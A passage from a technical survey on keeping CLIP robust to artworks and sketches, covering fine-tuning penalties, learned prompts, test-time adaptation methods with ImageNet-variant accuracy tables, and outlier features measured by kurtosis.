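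*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP's ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 with a penalty based on a measure of the network's simplicity. It reports gains over standard fine-tuning on ImageNet and on five shifted sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It also tests the penalty combined with weight averaging.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to use class labels. *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP* (2026) describes a self-supervised method that raised a ViT-H/14's average accuracy on ImageNet and its variants from 71.80% to 73.23%. The tuning still made the model slightly worse at a different task, matching pictures with captions, where accuracy fell from 74.78% to 73.78%.

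### Prompts learned from photographs

Another approach leaves both encoders alone and learns the prompt. An early method, CoOp, replaces the words around the class name with vectors that training can adjust:

$$w_k=T(p_1,\dots,p_M,\text{name}_k)$$

Here $T$ is the frozen text encoder, and $p_1$ to $p_M$ are learned vectors shared by all classes. Training computes the usual classification loss on labelled photographs and backpropagates it through the text encoder to update these vectors.

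Learning four shared prompt vectors allows far fewer ways to adapt to photographs than training a linear probe. Each vector has 512 numbers, so for a ViT-B/16 training adjusts 2,048 numbers, compared with 512,000 for a probe on 1,000 classes. The text encoder must also produce every class vector from a class name, so training can't pick out photographic features separately for each class. But the shared vectors still learn only from photographs, and they may have the same effect as the words "a photo of a" in a hand-written template, which lower CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R.

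Freezing the encoders does not by itself prevent losses on artworks and sketches. Chen and colleagues also tested RAda with both encoders frozen, training only its small attention layer. ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 78.1%, while ImageNet-R fell from 77.7% to 72.8% and ImageNet-Sketch from 48.2% to 46.9%. These losses are close to those of the linear probe. Although RAda is not a learned prompt, it shows how much a small add-on trained on ImageNet can reduce accuracy on other kinds of images.

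### Adapting to unlabelled test images

Test-time adaptation uses the pictures the model has to classify. It needs no labels, and it adjusts the model to sketches if the test consists of sketches. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 such methods in one code base with a ViT-B/16. They sort the methods by what changes at test time:

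- Parameter-based methods change numbers in the model, such as prompt vectors. The best known, TPT, makes many altered copies of a test picture and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then adjusts the prompt so that the averaged prediction has lower entropy, which means that it concentrates on fewer classes.
- State-based methods leave the model alone and keep a record of earlier test pictures. TDA, for example, stores the pictures that CLIP classified confidently and compares new ones with them.
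- Inference-based methods change neither the model nor a record. ZERO takes a vote among the most confident altered copies of the picture.

| Method | What it updates | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 66.72% | 73.98% | 46.08% |
| TPT | prompt vectors | 68.85% | 76.52% | 47.94% |
| TPS | a shift for each class vector | 70.29% | 79.30% | 50.28% |
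| TDA | stored test pictures | 68.43% | 75.06% | 48.57% |
| ECALP | a graph of stored pictures | 70.18% | 77.69% | 51.74% |
| OnZeta | estimated class frequencies | 71.12% | 75.48% | 52.06% |
| ZERO | nothing | 68.94% | 76.67% | 47.72% |

TPS has the largest gain on ImageNet-R, 5.3 points, and OnZeta has the largest on ImageNet-Sketch, 6.0 points. These gains are over zero-shot scores that match those of a single plain template. Compared with the same model using hand-written templates, TPS gains only 2.0 points on ImageNet-R and OnZeta gains 4.5 on ImageNet-Sketch, while TPT does worse than no adaptation on ImageNet-R.

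OnZeta gains 4.4 points on ImageNet and 6.0 on ImageNet-Sketch, which both have about 50 images per class, but only 1.5 on ImageNet-R, whose classes differ in size. Methods that estimate class frequencies may do best when classes are balanced, which is rare in real collections of drawings. Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. BCA, a state-based method, lowered it to 35.81% on sketches, although it helped on ImageNet-R.

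To find out what produces the gains, Huang and colleagues changed one part of TPT and TPS at a time:

1. More optimisation helped little for its cost. Raising the number of update steps from 1 to 20 took TPT from 52.0% to 56.1% and made it 15 times slower.
2. More evidence helped as much or more. With a single update step, using more altered copies of each picture added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS.
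3. Selecting the evidence mattered too. Keeping only the confident copies was worth about 3.0 points for TPT and 7.8 for TPS.
4. The exact measure of confidence hardly mattered. Entropy and the highest class probability both tracked accuracy closely, with correlations of −0.93 and 0.92, and worked about equally well as filters.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from good evidence in the test images and a reliable sign of which predictions are correct. This explains how ZERO can match TPT without changing any weights. TPT's starting accuracy of 52.0% is almost exactly its score on ImageNet-A, so these experiments seem to have used difficult photographs. It is reasonable to guess that the same factors matter equally for renditions, but the study doesn't test this separately.

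Adapting the model to each picture can ruin its accuracy if the changes accumulate. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) normally resets the prompt after every picture. Without the reset, accuracy fell below 10% within four blocks of 500 pictures and ended near 3%, because each wrong prediction pushed the prompt further in the wrong direction.

Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, try to make the first predictions more reliable before adaptation begins. Their method, SubTTA, finds the main directions along which the class vectors vary and those along which the test images' vectors vary. It then adjusts the encoder's normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, to make the two sets of directions overlap. The loss is

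$$\mathcal{L}=r-\lVert B_T B_V^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

where the rows of $B_T$ and $B_V$ are the $r$ main text and image directions. The loss is zero when both sets span the same space. Finally the method discards the part of each image vector that lies outside the text directions, on the theory that it describes things like background and style.

SubTTA's gains on artworks and sketches are small. Its best accuracy on ImageNet-R is 75.92%, compared with 73.97% for the unadapted model. Combined with BATCLIP, another method that adapts the model itself, it reaches 47.53% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 45.96%. Its gains on blurred and noisy photographs are larger, averaging about 8 points. Huang and colleagues likewise found that updating normalisation layers works better for such corruptions, which change the fine statistics of an image, than for changes of style.

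### Outlier features

ImageNet accuracy doesn't show how much robustness a model has lost in fine-tuning, so a sign inside the model would be useful. Crabbé and colleagues found a candidate in the image encoder's output vectors. In many zero-shot CLIP models, a few numbers in the vector, called outlier features, are far larger than the rest. Researchers had previously seen outlier features only in language models and other Transformers, but Crabbé and colleagues also found them in CLIP's convolutional ResNets.

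They measured them with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme. For an output vector $h$ with $d$ numbers, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\text{kurtosis}(h)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

They averaged this over ImageNet's test images. Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3. A vector of 512 numbers, one large and the rest zero, would have a kurtosis of about 510.

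Many of the robust zero-shot models had a kurtosis far above 3. Networks trained only on ImageNet labels stayed near 3, as did CLIP models trained only on ImageNet's photographs and their Flickr captions. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removed the outlier features. When Crabbé and colleagues moved step by step from the original to the fine-tuned weights, as WiSE-FT does, kurtosis closely followed effective robustness.

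Outlier features are a sign that a model is robust, but a low kurtosis doesn't prove that a model is fragile. Fine-tuned CLIP models have no outlier features and are still considerably more robust than networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. There is also no evidence that outlier features cause robustness. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that both result from training on large and varied data.

They also scored how much each direction in the output matters to the classifier, multiplying the weight the classifier gives it by how strongly typical images activate it. In the zero-shot models, one direction scored far above the average, and fine-tuning made it less dominant. They used labelled example images to find out what the top direction responds to. In OpenAI's two ViT-B models, it responded to "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated" surfaces. After fine-tuning, the top direction responded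 to martial arts gyms in the ViT-B/16 and to tennis courts in the ViT-B/32. This change from general patterns to particular scenes fits the idea that the tuned model learns what ImageNet's photographs contain. The zero-shot models are robust even though their top direction responds to texture, which is further evidence that relying on texture does not by itself make a model fail on renditions.
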